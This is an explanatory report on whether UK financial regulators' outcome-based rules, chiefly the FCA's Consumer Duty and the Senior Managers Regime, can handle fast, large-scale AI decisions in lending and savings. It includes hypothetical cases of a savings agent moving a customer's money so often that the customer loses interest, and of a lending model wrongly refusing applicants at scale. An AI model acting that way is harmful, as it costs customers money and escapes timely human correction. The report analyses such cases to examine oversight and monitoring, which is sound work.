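# Outcome-based regulation of fast, large-scale AI decisions: where it holds and where it breaks down

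## How outcome-based regulation works and what AI decisions change

Outcome-based regulation sets the result that a firm must achieve and leaves the method to the firm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms treat their customers, regulates much of retail finance this way. Its rules apply equally to decisions made by people and by computers, and the FCA has said that it plans no separate rulebook for artificial intelligence. Critics doubt that this approach can cope with systems that make thousands of decisions before anyone reviews one. Much of the disagreement is about how long a bad result takes to show and how many people it affects in the meantime.

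### Four ways to regulate a lender

A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 personal loan applications a day. A statistical model accepts or declines each one and sets the interest rate. A regulator that wants borrowers to get a fair deal could take four approaches.

A rule that prescribes a method might require a lender to look at three months of payslips and decline anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. An inspector can check this from the lender's files, and the lender knows before it lends whether it has complied. But the rule ties the lender to one way of assessing borrowers. A model that reads bank transactions might assess affordability more accurately than a payslip check, but using it would not count towards compliance. A lender can also follow every step and still lend to people who cannot repay.

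A regulator that sets a broad principle requires the lender to treat its customers fairly, wording that the FCA inherited from its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority. A principle covers practices that nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote it, but the lender may not learn what the regulator means by "fairly" until it is in trouble.

When a regulator sets an outcome, it focuses on what happens to the borrower rather than on what the lender does. It might require that few borrowers fall into serious arrears in their first year, or that people in similar circumstances pay similar rates. The lender may then use any model it likes. These outcomes are hard to check because arrears appear months after the loan, and there is no repayment record for people the lender turned away, so the lender never learns which refusals were mistakes.

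Requiring a management process means regulating how the lender looks after its model. The lender must validate the model before launch, document it, monitor its performance and retire it when it becomes outdated. Banks call this model risk management. This can catch faults before they harm customers, but a lender can follow the process carefully and still use a bad model.

Real regimes mix these approaches. Prescribed methods and management processes usually work as advance requirements, which a firm must meet before or during use of a system, whether or not any harm has occurred. A required outcome can also guide a firm in advance, but the regulator can judge only from results whether the firm achieved it. Outcome-based rules therefore rely more on after-the-fact enforcement, meaning the investigation, penalties and compensation that follow once somebody has found harm.

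### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is the FCA's main outcome-based instrument. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It adds three general obligations: to act in good faith, to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty groups its more detailed requirements under four outcomes.

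The products and services outcome requires the lender to design its loan for an identified group of people and to sell it to that group. Under the price and value outcome, what a borrower pays must be reasonable for what the borrower gets, which matters a lot when a model sets each rate individually. Consumer understanding covers whether customers get information they can follow, in time to use it. The fourth outcome, consumer support, covers how the lender helps customers after they take out the loan. A chatbot that kept giving a borrower in arrears the same unhelpful answers, with no way to reach anyone who could change a payment plan, would be a problem here.

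The Duty sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum arrears rate, so the lender chooses its own measures and defends them. The Duty is also closer to a principle than its name suggests, because the FCA judges the lender by what a reasonable firm would have done and does not require a good result for every customer. A default by a borrower who has lost a job is therefore not proof of a breach.

It also includes a management process. Firms must regularly monitor the results their customers get, look for groups who fare worse than others, and act on what they find. The firm's board must review a report on this at least once a year. If a firm finds that it has caused foreseeable harm, it must put matters right, with redress (compensation or correction) where appropriate. Firms largely decide for themselves how often to monitor. At 2,000 applications a day, one annual report to the board would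 cover about 730,000 decisions.

The FCA follows up with firms through supervision and enforcement. Supervision is continuous. Supervisors ask for data, visit firms, commission independent reviews, and can press a firm to change or halt a practice without first proving that it broke a rule. Enforcement is the formal process of investigation, fines, bans and published findings, and it often takes years. Guidance that comes out of supervision can reach firms that have done nothing wrong, without any firm being penalised first. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), released in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work, talks with industry and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can try out systems with the regulator's support. The Senior Managers Regime applies alongside both supervision and enforcement, and makes named executives personally answerable for their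 areas.

### From a bad decision to a deterrent

Because the lender is free to choose its method, much of the protection from outcome-based regulation depends on a chain of events after the decision. Suppose the company that supplies the lender's income records starts reporting weekly pay in a new format, and the model underestimates some weekly-paid applicants' incomes. As a result, it wrongly declines one applicant in a hundred, or twenty people a day.

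The harm starts at once. Some of the twenty borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, and others go without the car they would have driven to work. If the model had instead approved loans that people could not afford, the harm would have begun months later, with the first missed payments.

The detection lag is the time between the first harmful decision and the moment the lender or the FCA learns of the problem. Each applicant sees only one refusal and cannot tell whether it was a mistake, so few complain. The lender sees its acceptance rate fall by a percentage point, which might be normal weekly variation. Comparing weekly-paid with monthly-paid applicants would reveal the pattern, but someone has to think of doing it.

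Once the lender knows that weekly-paid people are doing badly, it has to find the cause before it can stop the right thing. The cause might be the model, the data, a changed threshold or a real change in who is applying. To trace it, the lender needs a record of which version of the model decided each case and on what inputs, and a supplier may hold part of that record. If the lender kept last month's version of the model, it may be able to switch back within the hour. Otherwise it has to pause lending or pass 2,000 applications a day to underwriters it may no longer employ. The time to stop runs from the first harmful decision to the last, so it includes the detection lag. If it is three months, about 1,800 people will have been wrongly refused.

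The next step is compensation. A lender can refund an overcharge, but for a refusal it has to find people who never became its customers and work out what each would have had. Finally, the FCA investigates, fines the lender and publishes its reasons, and other lenders check their own income data. How strongly they react depends on how likely they think they are to be caught and how severe they expect the consequences to be. The threat of a penalty cannot stop a lender from using a model it does not know is wrong; it can only make the lender look harder for errors.

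Each link takes time, and the later sections test the links.

### What "fast" and "scaled" mean

A decision is fast, as the term is used here, if it takes effect before a person could have checked it. It is large-scale if one system decides for a great many people, so that a single error repeats across all of them. A hundred underwriters make different mistakes, and a colleague may spot them. Speed and scale both predate AI. Lenders have relied on automated credit scores for decades, and computers have long executed share trades by fixed rules. AI extends automation to material that a person used to have to interpret, such as a claimant's letter or a photograph of a dented car. An AI system can also change without the firm's involvement when a supplier updates it.

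Scale can also make errors easier to correct. A lender that uses one model can correct all its future decisions by repairing that model, while retraining a hundred underwriters might take months. This helps only if the lender notices that the model needs repair.

The speed and scale of AI decisions vary across finance. Fraud blocks are about the fastest the public encounters, because a bank's model has to score a card payment while the shopper is still at the till. A wrong block can leave someone unable to pay for petrol, though a phone call will often lift it. Insurance claims move more slowly. An insurer may use a model to pay simple claims automatically and send doubtful ones to an investigator, so a systematic error can delay a whole class of claims. In customer service, an automated assistant can give thousands of people the same wrong answer about a deadline. Lenders make credit decisions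 in high volume, and the harm is hard to see, as the example of the weekly-paid applicants showed.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the institutions that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity (the ease with which firms can raise cash or sell assets), according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

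AI agents go beyond giving advice and carry out actions, such as making a payment or switching an account. As they spread, people move from operating a tool to approving what it proposes, and then to observing what it does. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, sets out this progression as a spectrum of autonomy.

### How much of this is happening

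The best regular evidence for Britain is a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) report its main results. The figures for comparison come from the third edition (Bank of England, 2024). "High materiality" is a firm's own rating of a system's importance, based on factors such as the number of customers it affects and its effect on the firm's finances.

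| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered in full |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Autonomy | 2% of AI uses decided fully autonomously | 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents |
| Understanding | 34% of firms claimed complete understanding of their AI, 46% partial | 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of in-house systems, 24% of third-party ones |
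| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Systems rated high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Share held by the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of named providers | 79% of cloud and compute relationships |

The rise from 75% to 86% is less reliable than it looks, because the two editions surveyed different firms and the regulators warn against comparing them directly. Big institutions also make up much of these samples. In 2024, 50 of the 118 respondents were UK banks. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The 86% figure therefore describes the firms that answered, and is probably a poor guide to AI use among small firms such as mortgage brokers.

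The two 2% figures for autonomy cannot show a trend, because one counts uses and the other counts firms. Both also leave out some of what AI does without a person. In 2024, some 55% of AI uses involved a degree of automated decision-making. DIGIT reports that in 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of these firms used them to support human decisions, but 46% of respondents had systems that could execute actions within predefined rules. The invented lender would belong in that 46% if it counted its model as an agent, because the model follows set thresholds and nobody reviews individual refusals. An error in the model could still affect twenty people a day. Firms are more cautious about using agents for sensitive tasks, and no more than 9% had agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to within a year. Automated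 customer communications are more common, with 16% of respondents using them now and 34% either using or planning them.

Firms understand their AI much less well when they buy it from a vendor. Wraight reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, and 54% named applying model risk management to vendors' models as a governance difficulty. This weakens the tracing link in the chain, because a lender that has to ask its supplier why the model declined someone will take longer to find out and may not get a full answer. The number of high-materiality systems rose, but their share fell from 16% to 7% because firms added low-stakes systems faster.

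Three suppliers hold 79% of reported cloud computing relationships. For models, the top three accounted for 44% of named providers in the 2024 edition, up from 18% in 2022. The Treasury has since designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which brings them under direct regulatory oversight.

The figures on firms' own controls give outcome-based regulation the least support. Among firms answering in full, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and about as many reviewed their systems periodically. Some firms without ongoing monitoring may still track arrears and complaints closely, as the Consumer Duty requires, but not monitor the AI system separately. They would see that weekly-paid borrowers were faring badly some time before they knew that the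 model was the cause.

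## The case that existing rules are enough

In early December 2025 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, reaffirmed that the regulator would not write rules specific to AI, because the technology changes "every three to six months", according to a law firm's briefing, BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). In February 2026 Rathi said on a podcast that the FCA's move to an outcomes-based approach "will mean less rules in the future" because "the Consumer Duty will do a lot of the work for us" (Insurance Times, 2026). That remark was about rules in general, and the report of it doesn't mention AI, but it explains why the FCA thinks it can do without AI rules. The regulator believes it already has a standard that covers AI.

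The position was not new. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* quotes an FCA update on AI, first issued in 2024, in which the FCA describes itself as a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator". The Mills Review found the framework a "credible foundation", as quoted by HSF Kramer. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) concludes that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

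The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says that firms have welcomed the refusal to bring in AI-specific regulation, but have also found it hard to work out how the existing rules apply in new and untested situations.

### Why the method should not matter

Under the principle of technology neutrality, regulators should judge what a firm does to its customers, whatever tools it uses. An applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses is no better off if a person, rather than an AI system, made the mistake. Financial Institutions News reports that four regulators, including the FCA, agree that existing regimes cover AI agents.

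A separate AI rulebook would also have to define AI, which is awkward because lenders have scored applicants with statistical formulas for decades. If the definition included the old scorecards, it would burden systems that supervisors already understand. If it excluded them, a lender could avoid the rulebook by keeping an older, less accurate model, and some borrowers would get worse decisions.

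One faulty model repeats its error across every application, so methods can differ in risk even when the rules are worded neutrally. The FCA's supporters can reply that the Duty's test of reasonableness already adjusts for this, because a reasonable firm that decides 2,000 applications a day by machine monitors its results more closely than one with a dozen underwriters. This reply works if firms can tell in advance how closely they should monitor their results.

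### What an open standard can do that a detailed rule cannot

Rathi's "three to six months" is a point about how long rules take to make. The FCA opened its first consultation on the Consumer Duty in May 2021, and the Duty took effect 26 months later, in July 2023. At Rathi's pace, AI would have changed four to eight times in that period. A rule that took that long to write might describe systems that firms had already retired, but a duty to avoid foreseeable harm cannot go out of date in the same way because it names no technology.

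The pace of change is a good argument against rules that describe a technology, but a much weaker one against rules that describe a precaution. For example, a requirement to record which version of a model decided each case would have suited credit scores in the 1990s and would suit language models now. Rapid change is a reason to write rules about precautions carefully, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to avoid them.

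Open wording also reaches harms that nobody at the FCA thought of. Suppose a bank offers an agent that moves savings to whichever account pays the most, and it moves one customer's money so often that the interest lost in transit exceeds the gain. A rulebook from 2023 would probably not have mentioned this, but the Duty covers it because the bank should have seen it coming. However, the Duty covers only "foreseeable" harm, meaning harm the firm could reasonably have expected. Some AI systems behave in ways that surprise their own makers, and harms from that behaviour may fall outside the Duty.

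The FCA chooses to leave some outcomes to the government. On the same podcast, Rathi said that certain questions of distribution were for the government, such as whether people who pay for insurance monthly should in effect subsidise wealthier customers who pay yearly. If a pricing model widened the gap between what these two groups pay, but each price could still be defended as fair value, the FCA might have no objection.

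The FCA's position also rests on firms knowing more about their models than supervisors do. A lender has its model's error history and perhaps the people who built it, while a supervisor has only what the lender sends. It therefore makes sense to let the lender choose the controls and to hold it responsible for the results. The argument is weaker for bought systems, which firms in the 2026 survey understood much less well than their own. Much of the knowledge about those systems lies with suppliers, which may not be subject to the Duty.

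Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking. Under a rule that caps repayments at 40% of income, a lender can approve people at 39.9% and point to the rule when they default. An outcome standard removes that excuse but not the paperwork. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) recommends that firms document and monitor their use of AI, their testing and any repairs, so that they can demonstrate compliance. A firm that worries about being judged in hindsight may well produce more paperwork than a detailed rule would have required, and that paperwork does not show that borrowers are doing well.

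### Checking every outcome

The most interesting argument for the FCA's approach is that AI makes outcomes easier to check. Firms have traditionally checked only a sample. A bank that takes 10,000 complaint calls a month might have staff listen to 100. If one call in a thousand contains a harmful answer, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of that month's ten bad calls. An AI system that reads every transcript could find most of them within days.

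It would also make mistakes. Suppose it recognises eight of the ten bad calls and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The staff would then have 208 calls to check, about 200 of them harmless. That is twice as many as they checked before, but they would find eight bad calls a month, where previously they found none in most months. These numbers are invented, but even with quite different ones, full checking is very useful when harm is rare and leaves a trace.

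Regulators can do this too. Latham & Watkins notes that the FCA describes itself as becoming an "agentic regulator".

Full checking fails where the outcome never appears in the data. A transcript records a wrong answer about a deadline, but there is no record of the repayments a wrongly refused borrower would have made. The checking system may also share the faults of the system it checks, particularly if both come from one supplier. Although full checking is possible, many firms do not yet monitor their AI continuously.

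### Who is on the hook

The Duty applies to firms, which pay their fines out of shareholders' money. The Senior Managers Regime makes a named person accountable as well. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

Before a firm can appoint someone to a senior post, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers) must approve them. The firm also writes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is answerable for. If the firm later breaks a rule, the regulator can see from the statements whose area it happened in.

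To hold the manager responsible, the regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing. Parliament at first meant to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that plan before the regime began. If the regulator proves its case, it can fine the manager, publish a censure or ban the person from working in the industry.

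The regulators have no fixed checklist for "reasonable steps". They consider what the manager knew or ought to have known at the time, whether the manager delegated to competent people and then supervised them, and how quickly the manager acted on a warning.

In the case of the lender whose model misread weekly pay and wrongly refused twenty people a day, the FCA would first have to show that the lender itself broke a rule, most likely by failing to monitor how different groups were faring. If the head of lending had asked for monthly figures split by how often applicants were paid, seen the problem in the first set and paused the model that day, they would have a strong defence, even though the model would already have wrongly refused about 600 people. Their defence would be much weaker if they had seen only a yearly average.

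No post in the regime specifically covers AI. The lending model might be the responsibility of the head of lending, who uses it, the chief risk officer, whose team validated it, or the head of operations, who bought it. The statements of responsibilities ought to settle which of them is accountable, but a firm that wrote its statements before it bought the model may find that they don't. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

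### The enforcement record

Regulators have fined few senior managers for the way they ran their part of a firm. The first person fined under the regime was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had to pay £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter of complaint. That case concerned his personal conduct, not his supervision of a system.

The case of Carlos Abarca is much closer to AI. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, run by a supplier from the same banking group, in April 2018. The move left large numbers of customers unable to use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing adequately.

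This is probably the best precedent for the claim that existing rules are enough. The regulator held an executive to account for a supplier's technology without a rule about that technology. But Abarca's personal fine came five years after the failure and was only about one six-hundredth of what the bank paid.

A small number of penalties could mean either that the regime has made managers careful or that regulators find these cases too hard to prove.

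Supporters of the regime reply that the number matters less than the kind of threat, because personal liability stops firms from treating fines as a cost of doing business. In an invented example, proper monitoring of a model costs £2 million, and going without it carries a 5% chance of a £20 million fine. The expected fine is £1 million, so a firm that cares only about money would skip the monitoring. But a manager who is personally liable could also be fined, which the FCA's rules forbid the firm to pay, or banned, which might cost ten years of earnings at £1 million a year. A 5% chance of such a ban is an expected loss of £500,000, far more than the manager's likely bonus for saving on monitoring.

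But if the manager puts the chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss falls to £10,000, and the bonus could easily outweigh it. The deterrent effect of personal liability therefore depends on what managers believe about the odds, and a thin enforcement record will not convince them that the odds are high. Fear of a long investigation, even one that ends without a penalty, may deter them more.

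### When the supplier changes the model

An executive's evidence, such as a validation report, a sign-off or committee minutes, tends to date from a system's launch. That was reasonable when models changed once a year, but AI models may update continuously, as Freshfields (2026) points out in a briefing on the Mills Review. If a supplier updates its model after launch, the lender's validation report describes the old version. The review sees a need to move from validation at launch towards live monitoring for problems such as drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change).

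On the Wednesday, the head of lending could show a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes and lets the lender stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. The lender could also keep a few thousand past applications, run them through the model every night, and raise an alarm if the answers change. This check needs no help from the supplier, but it would have missed the weekly-pay fault because the stored applications would still have had income records in the old format. To catch that fault, the lender would also have needed to watch the live results.

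Abarca's case suggests that a supplier's assurances are weaker evidence, though most firms rely on them. The FCA warned in October about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

An executive might also point to human review. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) records doubts among participants about what a "human in the loop" can mean as AI takes on more of the decisions. If five reviewers at the hypothetical lender shared its 2,000 daily applications, each would have about 72 seconds per application over an eight-hour day. Their approvals would be little evidence that anyone had checked the applications.

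The less an executive could have known about a change, the easier it is to argue that they did everything reasonable. If a lender bought a model it could not inspect, its managers would be harder to blame than if they had built one themselves.

The FCA can close this gap if it treats the choice to use such a model for lending as the unreasonable step, and it appears to have the power to do so already. A firm that does not understand how its models make decisions, or does not monitor what they produce, could breach the FCA's existing principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). If the FCA chose to use the principles this way, it could act on a potential risk to customers before any harm occurs, so the existing rules would depend less on after-the-fact enforcement than they first appear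 to.

### Old rules, new expectations

Two FCA documents from the autumn of 2026 show how much the existing rules can cover. The first, published on 19 October, is a collection of examples of good and poor practice. According to Latham & Watkins, it covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which means a firm's ability to keep its services running through a disruption. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples introduce no new requirements. FOW (2026) notes that the FCA has issued similar examples in other areas it supervises.

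On the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Rusu said major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Rusu also promised to work with industry and AI laboratories on a framework for agents that act for customers, including how to identify an agent and how a customer delegates authority to it. The FCA set no deadline for that framework.

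The second document is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement of 24 November addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA warned that AI agents can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain accountable whether they build an agent or buy one. The firm must establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over. A technology company must work out whether its product needs FCA authorisation, and the answer may change as it adds features. For example, an app that only displays loan offers might be outside the rules until it can apply for loans.

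The FCA followed this on 30 November by outlining good and poor practice for agents and saying that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). In separate advice to consumers, the FCA described the choice between approving each transaction and letting an agent work within preset limits, according to Business Quarter.

In the table, each expectation stands beside the existing rule that seems to support it.

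| What the FCA expects | Existing basis | What is different in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test results across customer groups | Consumer Duty monitoring | Firms examine what the AI system produces, as well as complaints and arrears |
| Answer for AI that comes from suppliers | Senior Managers Regime and outsourcing rules | Managers need evidence about a system that somebody else can change |
| Report significant AI failures and near misses | Reporting of major incidents | Firms report some events that harmed nobody |
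| Make an agent's authority clear to the customer | Consumer Duty and rules on consent to payments | Firms have to design and explain the limits on an agent |
| Check whether a product needs authorisation | The existing boundary of FCA regulation | Technology companies repeat the check as the product gains functions |

Little has changed in law. A firm does not break a rule merely by departing from an example of good practice. But once the FCA has published an example of poor practice, a firm that does the same thing will struggle to argue that its conduct was reasonable. The examples gradually become part of the standard, without the consultation and cost-benefit analysis that normally come with a formal rule.

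Lawyers already treat them that way. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and tells firms to compare their uses of AI with the published examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone took the October document as a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". Burges Salmon, another law firm, reviewed two speeches by the FCA and the Bank of England and found that nothing specific had changed, but that the regulators now acknowledged a "step change" from AI agents. Rundle, however, thought that the October findings shed little light on what the FCA expects. Firms could reasonably complain that they have more to live up to and are still not sure what it is.

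Lawyers expect the FCA to crack down on AI failings that it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Enforcement cases that ended in published findings would show whether the existing rules can support the new expectations when a firm contests them.

Interpretation also cannot extend the rules to products outside the FCA's remit. General-purpose chatbots are among these, so Rusu could only ask their makers for clearer disclaimers. In an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers, reported by EconoTimes, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to recourse after such a tool advised them on investment options. Existing rules may be enough for the firms they cover, but they leave out products that may now provide a good deal of financial advice.

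Collecting reports of near misses does not fit well with the rest of the FCA's case. A near miss has no bad outcome, so a regulator that collects these reports is checking how well a firm's systems work as well as how its customers fare. This is sensible for fast systems, but it goes beyond judging firms by results alone.

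## The case that something must be added

Most critics of the FCA's position accept that its rules cover AI but doubt that the regulator will notice harm soon enough. Some would leave the rules alone and change how the FCA supervises firms. The case for this comes mainly from the Mills Review. Others want advance requirements, so that a lender would have to test or limit its model before the model refused anyone. Their case draws on a parliamentary inquiry and on two papers in the economics of law, from 1984 and 1992.

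### Five levels of autonomy

Sheldon Mills, who helped build the Consumer Duty at the FCA, unsurprisingly calls the existing framework sound. The review drew on 140 written submissions, and the firms that replied wanted to know how to apply the current system rather than replace it. Their contentment is weak evidence, since firms have an interest in avoiding new rules. But Mills also identifies where each part of the framework starts to strain, which makes the review more useful to critics than its overall verdict suggests.

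Mills ranks AI systems by how much they leave for a person to do, on a five-level scale that draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng and colleagues (2025). At level 1, a person managing their savings is an operator who uses AI as a tool, perhaps to summarise an account's terms. At level 2, the person is a collaborator who compares accounts with the AI. At level 3, the AI draws up a plan for switching accounts and consults the person, who decides. At level 4, the AI prepares the transfer and the person approves it. At level 5, the AI moves the money by itself within limits agreed beforehand, and the person observes, perhaps by reading a log afterwards.

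Mills then rates five parts of British financial regulation at each level:

| | Level 1: operator | Level 2: collaborator | Level 3: consultant | Level 4: approver | Level 5: observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Senior Managers Regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible system-wide failure |
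| Boundary between advice and guidance | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point | Possible loophole |
| Boundary of FCA regulation | Effective | More complex | Emerging pressure | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |

The Consumer Duty works below level 5 because a person still makes or approves each decision, and the firm can ask whether that person understood it. Suppose a customer tells a savings agent in January to find the best rate, and the agent moves the money forty times by September. The Duty expects the firm to help customers make informed decisions, but this customer consented once, made none of the forty decisions, and may have lost money before learning of any of the moves.

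The Senior Managers Regime reaches its limit at the same level for a different reason. The regulator still knows which executive is accountable, but the executive finds it harder to show that they had any real control over what the system did. Mills thinks better tools for checking models, or future models that are easier to explain, could reduce this problem.

Operational resilience rules require firms to identify their important services and decide how long each can be interrupted before the harm becomes intolerable. These rules come under strain earlier, at level 4, because each firm plans for its own failures, while a fault in a shared model could hit many firms at once. The boundary of FCA regulation comes under strain earlier still, as general-purpose chatbots start to make personal recommendations without FCA authorisation.

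A system's level on the scale does not by itself show whether it will strain regulators. The hypothetical lender's model, which refuses people without review, is already at level 5. So were the simple credit scorecards that many lenders used decades ago, and regulators coped with them. Those scorecards changed only when the lender changed them, and Mills notes that many older systems behaved predictably once in use. Autonomy causes strain when the system can also change on its own or surprise its owner. A level 1 assistant can also do wide damage by spreading one wrong answer. If the FCA waited for firms to reach level 5 before adapting its rules, it would be late for some systems and would worry needlessly about others.

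Mills recommends that the FCA act now by pressing for live monitoring of models, tracking how far firms have moved along the scale, explaining how the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply at the higher levels, and speeding up its own rule-making. These recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider, and Mills sets no date or threshold at which the rules would have to be changed rather than just clarified.

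### Supervising in near real time

The largest change Mills proposes is to how the FCA itself supervises firms. At present, firms often have to work out what a rule requires, gather evidence and send in returns, which a supervisor compares with the FCA's expectations. Mills wants the FCA to build what the review calls an "agentic supervisory model". AI agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them, draft requests for more information and keep a log of unresolved issues. Other tools would track complaints, prices and customer outcomes across many firms in near real time.

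Human supervisors would still decide whether to step in. On Mills's scale, the FCA's agents could advise or prepare actions for approval but would never reach level 5.

This could make a big difference for the lender whose model misreads weekly pay. Suppose the lender gets 2,000 applicants a day, 200 of them paid weekly, and normally refuses 30%. Twenty extra refusals a day would barely show in the overall rate. But if they all fell on weekly-paid applicants, that group's rate would rise from 30% to 40%, while chance accounts for only about three points. A supervisor with daily figures for weekly-paid applicants could see the fault in a day or two. The lender could run the same comparison itself, but a supervisor would also run it for lenders that hadn't thought to.

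That works only if somebody has decided that lenders should report how often applicants are paid. Mills recognises that the model depends on timely, structured data from firms and suggests phasing it in, with simpler arrangements for small firms.

More data also means more false alarms. If 200 lenders each reported daily on 50 groups of customers, the FCA would have 10,000 comparisons a day. Even if chance alone crossed the alarm threshold only about once in 740 comparisons, supervisors would get 13 or 14 false alarms every day. Mills warns that the FCA must set its thresholds carefully so that closer monitoring does not discourage firms from taking reasonable risks.

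Faster supervision does not change the lender's legal position. The lender still chooses its own controls, and the FCA still steps in after the first bad decisions, though perhaps after 40 instead of 1,800. If 40 is still too many, a different remedy is needed.

Mills also recommends that the FCA test models itself, through its AI Lab, and stop relying solely on what firms and their suppliers report. The FCA would not certify models, so a lender would not need its approval to launch one.

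Mills finds the framework sound but asks the FCA to consider seeking new powers from the government. One request concerns the regime for critical third parties, which currently covers only suppliers whose failure could threaten the whole system. Another concerns the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without making every company that carries it out seek full authorisation. Mills also wants the FCA and other sector regulators to have direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, under which the Competition and Markets Authority now acts.

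The two findings are compatible, because "sound" describes the standards for regulated firms, and most of the new powers would cover companies and harms that those standards miss. But together they make it hard to claim without qualification that existing rules are enough. On Mills's account, the rules are enough for an FCA-regulated lender that controls its own model, provided that the FCA learns to watch it much more closely.

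### What Parliament asked for

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, wanted the authorities to act before something went wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, it accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a risky "wait and see" approach. It asked the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, the FCA to issue guidance by the end of 2026 on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties by the same date.

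The replies came out on 16 April, and all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label, as Wiles reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury disputed that the framework was ineffective, and the FCA repeated that its rules already applied to AI. The FCA also pointed to its testing services for firms and to the Mills Review, then under way, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

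Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest defence. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) listed years of work, including a 2022 discussion paper, 2023 principles for managing model risk, and surveys, roundtables and international projects. The Bank's evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but Breeden added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

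The Bank was not idle, but the charge that it waited is fairer if it means that the Bank gathered information while leaving firms' obligations alone. Apart from the 2023 principles, almost everything on Breeden's list is a way of learning about AI or sharing good practice, and the list contains almost no new obligations for lenders.

By early December 2026 the authorities had partly met the request about suppliers. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence, and the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of its "apparent inertia", as quoted in MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK’s financial system*. The Treasury has since designated four cloud businesses, within the Committee's deadline. But the MPs had also asked for AI suppliers, and none of the four mainly develops AI models.

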